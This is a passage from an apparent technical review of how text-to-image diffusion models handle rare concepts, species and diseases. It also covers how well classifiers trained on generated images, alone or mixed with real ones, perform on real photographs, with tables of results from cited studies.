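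A better FID did not always bring more variety. On ImageNet-LT, after 900,000 training steps, the full method improved FID for the rare classes from 33.9 to 22.5. Over all classes, precision rose from 70.3% to 75.7%, but recall fell from 18.6% to 17.3%. Oversampling alone reduced recall to 16.6%, perhaps because the network saw the same few pictures of rare classes, such as the 13 of red wine, more often. A variant that applies the first loss to the network's last layer raised recall to 21.3%, but its overall FID was slightly worse than the main version's (16.4 compared with 15.1). All these runs used strong guidance, which probably lowered recall throughout. None of the recall figures is for the rare classes alone.

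### Rare concepts in web data

Text-to-image models learn from web collections that are far more uneven than CIFAR-10-LT. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) argues that how often a concept appears in the training data determines how well image-text models perform on it, and that steady improvement takes exponentially more examples.

In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues tested how well Stable Diffusion generates rare classes. They counted how often the name of each ImageNet class occurs in the captions of LAION-2B, generated 100 images per class, and used a classifier to check whether each image showed the intended class. Accuracy was high for common classes but fell to about 50% for the rarest quarter, which includes pay phones and oxygen masks. The classes that failed generally had fewer than 10,000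 training examples.

The web result is only a correlation. A rare object may also be hard to draw, or its name may have several meanings. The long-tailed experiments suggest that rarity itself matters, because image quality falls when researchers make ordinary classes rare. But they also make the web result puzzling, since several thousand pictures of pay phones should be enough to learn what one looks like.

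Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model has learned rare classes but can generate them from only a small part of its starting noise. For a common class, training covers most of the noise space, so nearly any starting point works. Their method, SeedSelect, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the starting noise until the generated image resembles a few real photographs of the rare class, both in CLIP features and in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses internally.

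People compared images from SeedSelect with images from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on real photographs of each class. For rare ImageNet classes, they chose SeedSelect's image as the better match in 69% of cases, the fine-tuned model's in 16%, and neither in 15%. Variety, measured by recall over all of ImageNet, did not improve; it was 0.18 with SeedSelect and 0.20 with ordinary sampling.

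The search's success does not prove that the model had already learned the class, because the search adjusts thousands of numbers to match real photographs, which may supply information that the network lacks. The 50% accuracy is simpler evidence because the model generated those images from random noise, without photographs. On average, a correct picture of one of the rarest classes takes only about two attempts, though some classes are surely much worse. For concepts with just a few examples in LAION-2B, even the search gave poor images.

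### Species

Species are a harder test, because two bird species may differ only in their wing markings. *TaxaAdapter* tested several models on 1,103 species, one from each taxonomic family in its dataset. A classifier trained on real photographs checked whether each generated image showed the right species.

| Model | Right species | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.2% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
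| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.9% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1.8% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | 30.7% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | 1.8% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| TaxaAdapter | 61.4% | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Without fine-tuning, the newer models were hardly better at drawing the right species and had much lower recall, in line with the audits of everyday objects. Of the three untuned models, FLUX.1-dev had the highest precision and the lowest recall. Its animals looked fairly realistic but varied little, and they were usually the wrong species.

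TaxaAdapter leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and adds a small module. The module receives a description of the species from BioCLIP, a network trained to match taxonomic names with photographs. For this test, the module was trained on 500,000 photographs of species, which gives it a large advantage over the untuned models. A version trained on a million photographs had a better FID than the untuned models on species with only one training image (32.2, compared with 43.4 for Stable Diffusion 1.5), but *TaxaAdapter* does not report recall for those species.

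Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, tried to improve Stable Diffusion's images of species without retraining it. As noise increases, images of different species become statistically indistinguishable. They calculated the noise level at which this happens for each species and used it to decide when to apply guidance. A second version also blends in a noisy copy of a real photograph of the species.

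| Sampling method | Recall, iNaturalist | Coverage, iNaturalist | Recall, CUB birds | Coverage, CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline guidance | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Guidance timed for each species | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Timed guidance and a real photograph | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Even in the best run on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, 69% of the real photographs had no generated image nearby. The gains are also small, and the iNaturalist coverage scores have margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04. Some of the variety in the last row may come from the real photograph.

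The low scores don't all come from rarity, though. In the same study, DiT-XL/2 had a recall of 0.23 and a coverage of 0.35 on ordinary ImageNet classes with baseline guidance. Its published recall on ImageNet is 0.57, so the study's settings seem to produce low scores in general. The ImageNet and species runs used different models, but their scores differ much less than the species coverage of 0.27 suggests on its own.

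### Steering towards rare images

Other methods push samples towards regions where the model's density is low. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) targets images that lie on the data manifold, roughly the set of realistic images, but have a density below a threshold ε under the model. The first condition is essential because malformed images also have low density. A method that targets only low density could produce a realistic but unusual image, such as a terrier on a boat, or a malformed one, such as a dog with a head at each end. *Boost-and-Skip* starts sampling from noise with a higher variance than usual, so more samples start from unusual points.

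Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, instead reverse classifier guidance. Their sampler aims at a density proportional to

p(x_t|y) p(y|x_t)^(−a) p(y|x̂₀)^b

where y is the class, x_t is the noisy image and x̂₀ is the model's current prediction of the finished image. The factor with exponent −a pushes the sample away from images that the classifier finds typical of the class. The last factor pulls the predicted image back towards the class, to keep it recognisable.

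On small ImageNet images, one setting raised recall from 0.63 to 0.65 and worsened FID from 2.1 to 3.0. Another raised recall to 0.67 and worsened FID to 4.2. An earlier method that used extra trained networks reached a recall of 0.68 with an FID of 5.7. More bad images could explain both the higher recall and the worse FID, so the coverage metric would have been a better test.

The problem is easier to see in mazes, because a program can check every answer. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) used a diffusion model to plan routes through a maze. Steering the model towards low density produced valid routes it had been missing, but also invalid ones. A correction step moved the invalid routes back towards valid ones. Photographs can rarely be checked this way, because an odd-looking beetle could be a mistake or a rarely photographed species.

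*Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) uses a separate image network, rather than the generator's own density, to estimate how rare an image is. The generator's density reflects its gaps, so an image can have low density simply because the generator seldom makes that kind. The separate network removes this dependence on the generator, but it was also trained on a limited collection of images.

### Rare diseases

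Medical image datasets are long-tailed because some diseases are rare and because privacy rules and cost limit how many scans researchers can collect. Most work on generating images of rare diseases aims to balance the training data of classifiers. For example, *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates chest X-rays by combining one patient's anatomy with signs of disease described in text. For rare conditions, the method adapts SeedSelect's search for good starting noise.

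Remedies that work on everyday photographs may not work on medical images. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) points out that classes of skin lesion lie much closer together than the classes in the datasets on which earlier methods did well. Borrowed features are a greater danger here because a rare lesion generated with the features of a common one may show the wrong disease, whereas a tulip with too much grass around it is still a tulip.

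The coverage figures for brain scans and heart ultrasounds in earlier sections are for whole collections, and a generator could get the same figures whether or not it produces images of a rare disease. Measuring coverage for the disease alone is difficult because real scans of it are scarce. If a hospital has 20 scans of a disease and a generator covers 10 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The estimate may also be too high, because 20 scans lie far apart in feature space, so the balls around them are large. Pooling scans from many hospitals would help with both problems.

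### Missing knowledge or missing samples

The thinned datasets are the clearest cases of a model lacking information about a class. A model that has seen five worms can learn about other worms only indirectly, from other animals. But the oversampling result shows that a model can also generate a rare class less well than its training images allow, because training gave those images too little weight. More training on the same images can correct this second problem.

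When image generators draw the wrong species, much of the problem is that they have not learned which features go with the name. *TaxaAdapter* tests its module on 51 bird species absent from the module's own training data. The share of images showing the right species rose from 9.6% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone to 38.8% with the module. The image network was the same in both cases, so it could already draw many of the right features but did not connect them to the species' names. BioCLIP may have learned about some of these birds in its own training. Adding detailed descriptions of a species to the prompt also improved the standard models, but they still did worse than TaxaAdapter.

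Unusual combinations are closer to sampling gaps. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a model that can draw dolphins and thorns separately may leave out the thorns when asked for a thorny dolphin, because ordinary dolphins dominate its training data. Pay phones and similar classes probably belong in this group too, if random sampling produces some correct images. A user can generate several images and discard the failures, but this doesn't make the correct ones more varied.

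Better-timed guidance closed only a little of the species gap, which suggests that guidance is not the main cause. When images of a concept stay poor even after a search guided by real photographs, it is more likely that the generator did not learn the concept well. For rare diseases, there are often too few real scans to tell whether this is the cause.

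## Classifiers trained only on generated images

Researchers can look for missing variety without choosing a feature extractor by training a classifier on generated images. They generate a labelled dataset, train a classifier on it from scratch, and measure its accuracy on real photographs, which is called the synthetic-to-real accuracy. If the generator matched the real distribution, this classifier would do about as well as one trained on real photographs. A classifier trained only on terriers in profile on grass, however, will probably fail on a photograph of a terrier asleep on a boat.

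The comparison is fair only if the real and generated datasets are the same size and both classifiers get the same training. For example, *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) trains ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical settings on real and on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes.

A bad generator can still score well on this test. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, point out that a generator that copied its training set would get a perfect score. A generator that mixed perfect images with pure noise would too, because a classifier can learn to handle the noise without getting worse at real images. A low score can come from missing variety, but also from wrong labels, unnatural texture, or a style that differs from the test photographs.

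### Early results with GANs

Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class, then trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images. They compared BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, with VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into tokens and generates the tokens autoregressively. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting that limits how unusual its random inputs can be. Lower values make the images more typical but less varied.

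| Training images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |

BigGAN-deep had a far better Inception Score and FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its images were worse training data. The truncation results are some of the clearest evidence that a lack of variety can ruin a training set. Truncation made the same generator's images easier to recognise, but lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on them from 42.7% to 5.1%.

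Per-class scores can reveal specific gaps in coverage. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised some real images in every class. This fits the theory that training by likelihood discourages mode dropping, but the pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10. There, a classifier trained on images from PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 71.9% and 76.4% for two GANs and 92.6% for real images.

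### Stable Diffusion as a source of training data

In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of 100 ImageNet classes. With class names as prompts and the default guidance strength of 7.5, accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 87.4% when training on real images. Lowering guidance to 2.0 raised accuracy to 63.5%.

Some generated images had the wrong content, such as butterflies for the prompt "papillon", which is a dog breed but also the French word for butterfly. Adding the dictionary definition to the prompt fixed such errors. Placing each object in a randomly chosen scene, such as a kitchen or a forest, raised accuracy from 46.9% to 51.5% at the default guidance but made little or no difference at a guidance of 2.0. The weaker guidance may already have supplied much of the variety that the scenes added.

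When prompts included the definition, generating ten times as many images raised accuracy from 64.8% to 72.4%. Accuracy was still 72.4% with twenty times as many images and reached 73.3% with fifty times as many.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, studied this scaling more closely. They generated up to 64 million images with Stable Diffusion and fitted the classifier's loss L to a power law in the number of images D:

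L ∝ (1/D)^k

A larger k means extra images help more, and k was smaller for generated images than for real ones. The law held for up to about 4 million images. Beyond that, the curves flattened, partly because the classifier was too small to benefit from more data. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs of the same classes, training on 64 million generated images gave 55.0% accuracy, while training on half a million real ones gave 55.7%.

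Fan and colleagues mainly blame classes that the generators could not draw correctly. Classes gained more from extra data when an ordinary ImageNet classifier could recognise the generated images. Variety within a class was almost unrelated to these gains. The researchers suggest that their variety measure may be too noisy for single classes, but even so, a loss of accuracy may not always be due to missing variety.

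### The retrieval baseline

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared fine-tuning a CLIP model on images generated by Stable Diffusion with fine-tuning it on real images from LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's training set. They searched LAION-2B for real images of each class, such as aircraft, by matching class names in the captions or by CLIP similarity.

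The original CLIP features gave 64.9% accuracy on a test of recognising aircraft models. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Fine-tuning needed 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy it reached with 15,000 retrieved ones. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks (aircraft, cars, flowers, textures and ImageNet).

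To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This gave the photographs the generator's artefacts but kept most of their content. Even slight artefacts lowered accuracy for aircraft, but they had little effect for ImageNet until the amount of noise was fairly large. Heavily altered photographs still made better training data than fully generated images, so artefacts explain only part of the gap.

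Wrong details probably explain some of the rest. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, and the generated ones often had the wrong number. But photographs altered so much that their engines and wheels were damaged were still better training data than generated images. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the altered photographs kept the composition of real ones. If so, generated images differ from real photographs in the kinds of picture they include as well as in their details.

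These experiments fine-tuned a model pretrained on LAION-2B, so the results may differ for classifiers trained from scratch. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training images, which outsiders don't have for closed models and many open ones.

### Thirteen models from 2022 to 2025

All these generators date from 2023 or earlier. *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, which Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, found that newer generators are worse sources of training data, even though they make more realistic pictures and follow prompts better.

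The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes and generated 500 images per class with each of 13 open models, using class names as prompts and a guidance strength of 2.0. The distilled models used four sampling steps and the others used 50. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 images, then tested it on real ImageNet photographs and on new images from the same model.

| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
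|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
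| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

No later model matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the decline was not steady. Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5 Medium did better than 2.1 and XL, and Lumina 2.0 did better than FLUX.1-dev. Excluding distilled models, average accuracy was 35.5% for models from 2022 and 2023, 29.6% for those from 2024, and 17.3% for the two from 2025. Each distilled model did worse than its slower counterpart, which is consistent with the evidence that distillation often narrows a model's output.

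The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly labeled 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs. Its high score on new Qwen-Image pictures means that poor training cannot explain the low score on photographs. Qwen-Image seems to draw each class so uniformly that the classes are easy to tell apart, and what the classifier learns does not carry over to real photographs.

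Adamkiewicz and colleagues also used the same generated images to train networks to find objects and to outline them. SAM 3, a model that locates objects in pictures, drew the boxes and outlines for these images. In the table, the detection score (average precision) measures how well a network finds objects and places boxes around them, and the segmentation score (mean intersection over union) measures how well predicted outlines overlap the correct ones. Both run from 0 to 100.

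| Source of training images | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 12.6 |

(A summary table in the paper gives a segmentation score of 47.6 for real photographs, but this is a detection score in the wrong column.)

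Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, an advantage the classifiers did not have, but their scores still fell with each newer model. These results show that the problem extends beyond classification, but they are not independent evidence about its cause because the training images were the same.

### Coverage, and what captions restored

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured density and coverage with CLIP features. Across the 13 models, accuracy on real photographs tended to be higher when coverage was higher and density lower. Many of the worst training sets had high density and low coverage, meaning the generated images clustered around a limited set of real ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and Sana scored low on both measures, which suggests that many of their images were unlike any real ones. XL, for instance, tended to produce art-like pictures when the prompt was only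 a class name. Newer models tended to put one sharp object in the middle of the frame, against a plain or blurred background.

They then replaced the class names with detailed captions. A language model looked at each real training image and wrote two or three sentences about its objects, background and camera angle. With these captions as prompts, coverage rose substantially and so did accuracy on real photographs. The models that had done worst with class names improved the most. (The paper contradicts itself on whether captions raised or lowered density.)

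The models could therefore produce much of the variety missing from the original datasets. As in the audits of text-to-image models, the main problem was what they produced by default. But the variety had to come from the captions. In another test, Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept 500 images per class but used only 100 different captions, with five images for each. Using fewer captions hurt most for the models that depended on captions to do well, as one would expect if their images for any one caption are much alike.

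Captions of real images are a best case. Anyone with 500 real photographs of each class to caption could train on the photographs instead.

### Texture, labels and compression

Most text-to-image models work on a compressed form of images. An autoencoder compresses the images and turns the generator's output back into pixels, losing fine detail in the process. To measure this effect, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real training photographs through three autoencoders without using a generator.

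| Autoencoder applied to real photographs | Accuracy | Accuracy using only fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 37.1% |
| FLUX | 70.6% | 37.7% |

Compression lowers accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier is given only fine detail, but by only two or three points on ordinary images. The loss is about the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, so compression cannot explain why accuracy is 45.5% with one and 19.3% with the other. Ravuri and Vinyals found a similarly small loss, from 73.1% to 69.9%, when they passed ImageNet through VQ-VAE-2's autoencoder.

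Generated images have a more serious problem with texture than with shape. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one classifier that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, so it has to rely on texture, and another that uses only estimated depth maps, which keep shapes but remove texture and colour. The performance gap between training on real and generated images was much larger for the texture classifier. Captions improved the shape classifier but did little for the texture classifier, so better prompts don't seem to fix texture.

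Generators differ in coarser features as well as fine texture. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a network to sort images by which of four models made them. The network was right 100% of the time, even after heavy blurring.

Wrong labels matter for some classes, such as the papillon, but they are unlikely to explain the decline from older to newer models, because classifiers trained on real photographs recognised most of the generated images fairly well. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may be an exception. A classifier trained on its images scored only 51.6% on images from the same generator, which could mean that many of them did not show the intended class clearly.

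The best evidence for missing variety comes from changing the guidance strength of a single model. Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 1.3 million images at each of several strengths, with captions of real ImageNet photographs as prompts. As the strength rose from 2 to 10, the images' recognisability score rose from 0.57 to 0.73, while their variety score fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The accuracy of classifiers trained on these images dropped from 55.0% to 33.6% on real photographs. The labels were becoming more reliable and the autoencoder had not changed, so neither can explain the drop. Strong guidance also distorts colour and texture, which may account for some of it.

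No experiment measures exactly how much each cause contributes to the 54-point gap between FLUX.1-dev and real photographs. Compression accounts for a small part, and texture for an unknown part that captions do not recover. Captions help by improving the content of the images, which are more varied but also have fewer errors from misunderstood class names and compositions closer to those of the test photographs.

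### Would other settings change the result?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance strength of 2.0 for every model, though the best setting may vary. When Fan and colleagues used class names as prompts, the accuracy of classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images fell from 48.1% at the best strength, 1.5, to 26.1% at a strength of 10. That 22-point drop is nearly as large as the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

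But 2.0 is low for a text-to-image model, and it is close to the strengths at which Backour and colleagues got the best FID scores from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That model's accuracy was still 38.9%, below the 45.5% of version 1.5. The objection is stronger for FLUX.1-dev, which takes the guidance strength as an input instead of combining two predictions, so 2.0 does not mean the same thing for that model. Testing a range of guidance strengths for each model would show how much of the decline is due to guidance.

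Using bare class names as prompts is a larger weakness, because newer models are often trained on long captions. Accuracy improves with captions, so ranking models by their accuracy with class names does not show which can draw the most. It does show how they compare when someone builds a dataset in the simplest way.

Writing more varied prompts without looking at real images is difficult. Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt for Stable Diffusion at a guidance strength of 2, again with 1.3 million images for each kind. They scored how recognisable and how varied the images were.

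| Prompt | Recognisability | Variety | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
| Class name and dictionary definition | 0.62 | 0.70 | 45.1% |
| Sentences written by a language model | 0.32 | 0.85 | 38.4% |
| 80 fixed templates, such as "a photo of the large tench" | 0.51 | 0.79 | 49.9% |
| Class name and captions of real ImageNet images | 0.57 | 0.76 | 55.0% |

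The language model's sentences produced the most varied images but the lowest accuracy, because many images no longer clearly showed the class. It was an early model, and a current one would probably write better prompts. Still, the result shows that variety helps only if the images remain correct. Captions of real images produced less variety than the sentences but much higher accuracy, probably because the images varied in the same ways as the test photographs.

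The thirteen models are all open, and none is newer than August 2025. Closed models could behave differently. Imagen, a Google model that was not public at the time, gave the best result in the tests by Fan and colleagues. It reached 61.5% with captions, compared with 55.0% for Stable Diffusion. But the January 2026 audit of OpenAI's and Google's image models found that short prompts produced very uniform people, so there is no reason to assume that closed models avoid the problem.

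Another objection to the test is that ImageNet has its own typical subjects and compositions, which generators trained on the wider web were not meant to copy. Part of the lost accuracy therefore measures distance from ImageNet rather than from real images in general. This applies to every text-to-image model in the comparison, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it does not by itself explain why the newer models did worse, unless developers have since moved their models further from ordinary photographs, as fine-tuning for attractive images may have done.

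### Why a good score on generated images proves little

Testing a classifier only on generated images, as a developer without real test images might, can miss severe failures on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) describes a classifier that gives the best possible answer in the region of real images that the generator covers and the worst possible answer in the region it never reaches. No classifier can do better on generated images, so testing on more of them would not reveal the problem. This remains true even if the generated distribution is extremely close to the real one in Wasserstein distance.

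The classifier's extra error on real images can be bounded if neither its output nor the true label probabilities change abruptly between similar images. Each generated image that the classifier gets right is the center of a ball, with a larger radius where both the classifier and the true probabilities are more decisive. The extra error is then at most the probability that a real image falls outside all the balls. This is a coverage condition, much like recall.

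Odunlami and colleagues studied 32,200 images of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, generated by FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The prompts were captions of real ImageNet photographs, which matched the content of the generated images to that of the real ones. A network could still tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones.

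Ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 different networks on generated images alone. The networks that scored higher on generated test images generally scored higher on real ones too. For Qwen-Image, the score on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation in the score on real ones.

This is consistent with the low accuracy that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found for Qwen-Image. Accuracy on generated images can help in choosing between networks trained on the same generator's output, but it is a poor way to choose the generator. Across the 13 generators in their study, the two accuracies have a correlation of about −0.45, so generators whose images were easier to classify tended to be worse sources of training data.

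### Where generated images work well

Several studies report that generated images can match or beat real ones, but most of them use an easier or different test. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a network on 1.3 million generated ImageNet images, then used it to extract features from real, labelled photographs in ten other datasets and trained a simple classifier on the features for each dataset. The average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 65.7% and 66.5% for two networks trained on real ImageNet images. On ImageNet's own classes, the network trained only on generated images scored 42.9%, compared with 76.1% and 80.1% for the two trained on real images.

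A network can learn useful features, such as edges, parts and shapes, from an unrepresentative set of images. It then learns from real photographs where the boundary between two classes lies. For aircraft, Geng and colleagues found that 500,000 generated images and 15,000 retrieved ones gave almost equally good features. Accuracy was about 72% for both after a final classifier was trained on real images, but without that step it was 28.9% for the generated images and 39.5% for the retrieved ones.

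*When Pretty Isn't Useful* describes StableRep as evidence that self-supervised learning, which trains a network without class labels, can work at least as well on generated images as on real ones. StableRep generates several images from each of millions of captions and trains the network to give images from the same caption similar features. The captions bring in much of the variety of the real images they describe, and training without class labels avoids the harm that wrong labels can do.

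Another project, SynCLR, trained a network on images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions, which a language model had written about the subjects of the tests. The network did better than a CLIP model trained on all of LAION-2B, even though Stable Diffusion had learned from that same collection. Geng and colleagues argue that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using generated images, because those images were chosen to suit the tests and the real ones were not. Their retrieval baseline uses real images that were also chosen to suit the tests, and generated images have no advantage over it. They cite an exception in medicine, where a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to real medical images gave better training data than medical images retrieved from LAION. In that case the generator had learned from images that the retrieval did not include.

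Classifiers trained on generated images can also outperform those trained on real images when the test images are unlike ordinary photographs. Fan and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a million real images with classifiers trained on a million images generated from the 80 fixed templates.

| Test images | Trained on real ImageNet photographs | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|
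| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 66.7% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 29.4% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 40.3% | 52.9% |

Some of the templates specify drawings, cartoons and sculptures, which ImageNet mostly leaves out, so the generated images covered part of the test distribution that the real training photographs missed. Classifiers trained on the generated images did much worse on photographs.

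Training CLIP models on generated images has given more modest results. SynthCLIP used generated captions as well as generated images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports that this worked on a large scale but needed far more data than training on real pairs. Fan and colleagues kept real captions from LAION-400M, a smaller web collection, and replaced the images with ones from Stable Diffusion at a guidance strength of 1.5. Training on 371 million generated images gave an average accuracy of 48.8% on 15 datasets, compared with 49.8% for 16 million real images.

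## Adding generated images to real ones

A classifier trained only on generated images can't learn about kinds of images the generator never makes. But most people who train classifiers have some real photographs, and these can fill the gaps. Suppose 1,000 real dog photographs include ten of terriers on boats, and a generator never puts a dog on a boat. Adding 1,000 generated images leaves all ten boat photographs in the training set, and the classifier may learn more about ordinary dogs from the added images.

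Adding generated images risks diluting rare real ones. Training minimises the average error over all the images, and the boat photographs' share of that average falls from 1% to 0.5% with one generated image per real one, and to 0.1% with nine. Generated images should therefore help when they add correct variety, but hurt when they outweigh rare real images.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, put this trade-off into a formula. With n real images, α generated images per real one, and a total variation distance d between the real and generated distributions, they bound how much worse a classifier does than the best one its design allows:

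excess error ≲ 2αd/(1 + α) + √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)) + other terms

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and ≲ hides constant factors. The other terms include the classifier's error on its training images. For 45,000 real images, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term falls by about 0.0024 while the first rises by d. Taken literally, the bound would improve only if the distribution of generated images almost exactly matched that of real ones.

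Actual generators are far from that. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from a diffusion model's imitations of them. The network was right more than 98% of the time, which implies that d is at least 0.96. The same kind of generated images still improved classifiers, because many of the differences between real and generated images don't affect which class an image belongs to. The bound covers the worst case, and Kua and Song use it only to explain the direction of their results.

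### When generated images outweigh real ones

Early attempts on ImageNet mostly failed. Ravuri and Vinyals found in 2019 that adding generated images to real ones lowered classifier accuracy for almost every generator they tested. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues did better by first fine-tuning Google's Imagen on ImageNet's training photographs. They also used very weak guidance. Adding 1.2 million generated images to about as many real ones raised the accuracy of all 12 classifiers they tried by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

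They then kept adding images for one classifier, a ResNet-50:

| Generated images per real image | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% |
| 1 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 76.8% |
| 4 | 76.3% |
| 6 | 75.5% |
| 9 | 73.7% |

The gain disappeared at four generated images per real one, and at nine the classifier did clearly worse than with no generated images. But with images of 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was still rising at nine to one. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images contain less information to learn from, so adding generated ones can help more.

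Developers can limit dilution by fixing the share of real images in each training batch. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), which trains object detectors, draws each image in a batch from the real set with probability one half, so real images keep half the weight even when generated images outnumber them ten to one. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, report that a half-and-half mixture raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by nearly 4 points. Without it, real images would have made up less than a tenth of each batch.

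### Mixing ratios since 2025

Wang and colleagues compared three sources of extra images for classifying 100 ImageNet classes. They started with 6,500 real photographs, 65 per class, and added either more real photographs, images from a diffusion model trained only on the original 6,500, or images from Stable Diffusion 3, which was trained on a huge outside collection.

| Extra images per original photograph | Real photographs | Generator trained on the 6,500 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
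|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 67.4% | 36.3% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 36.6% | 64.8% |

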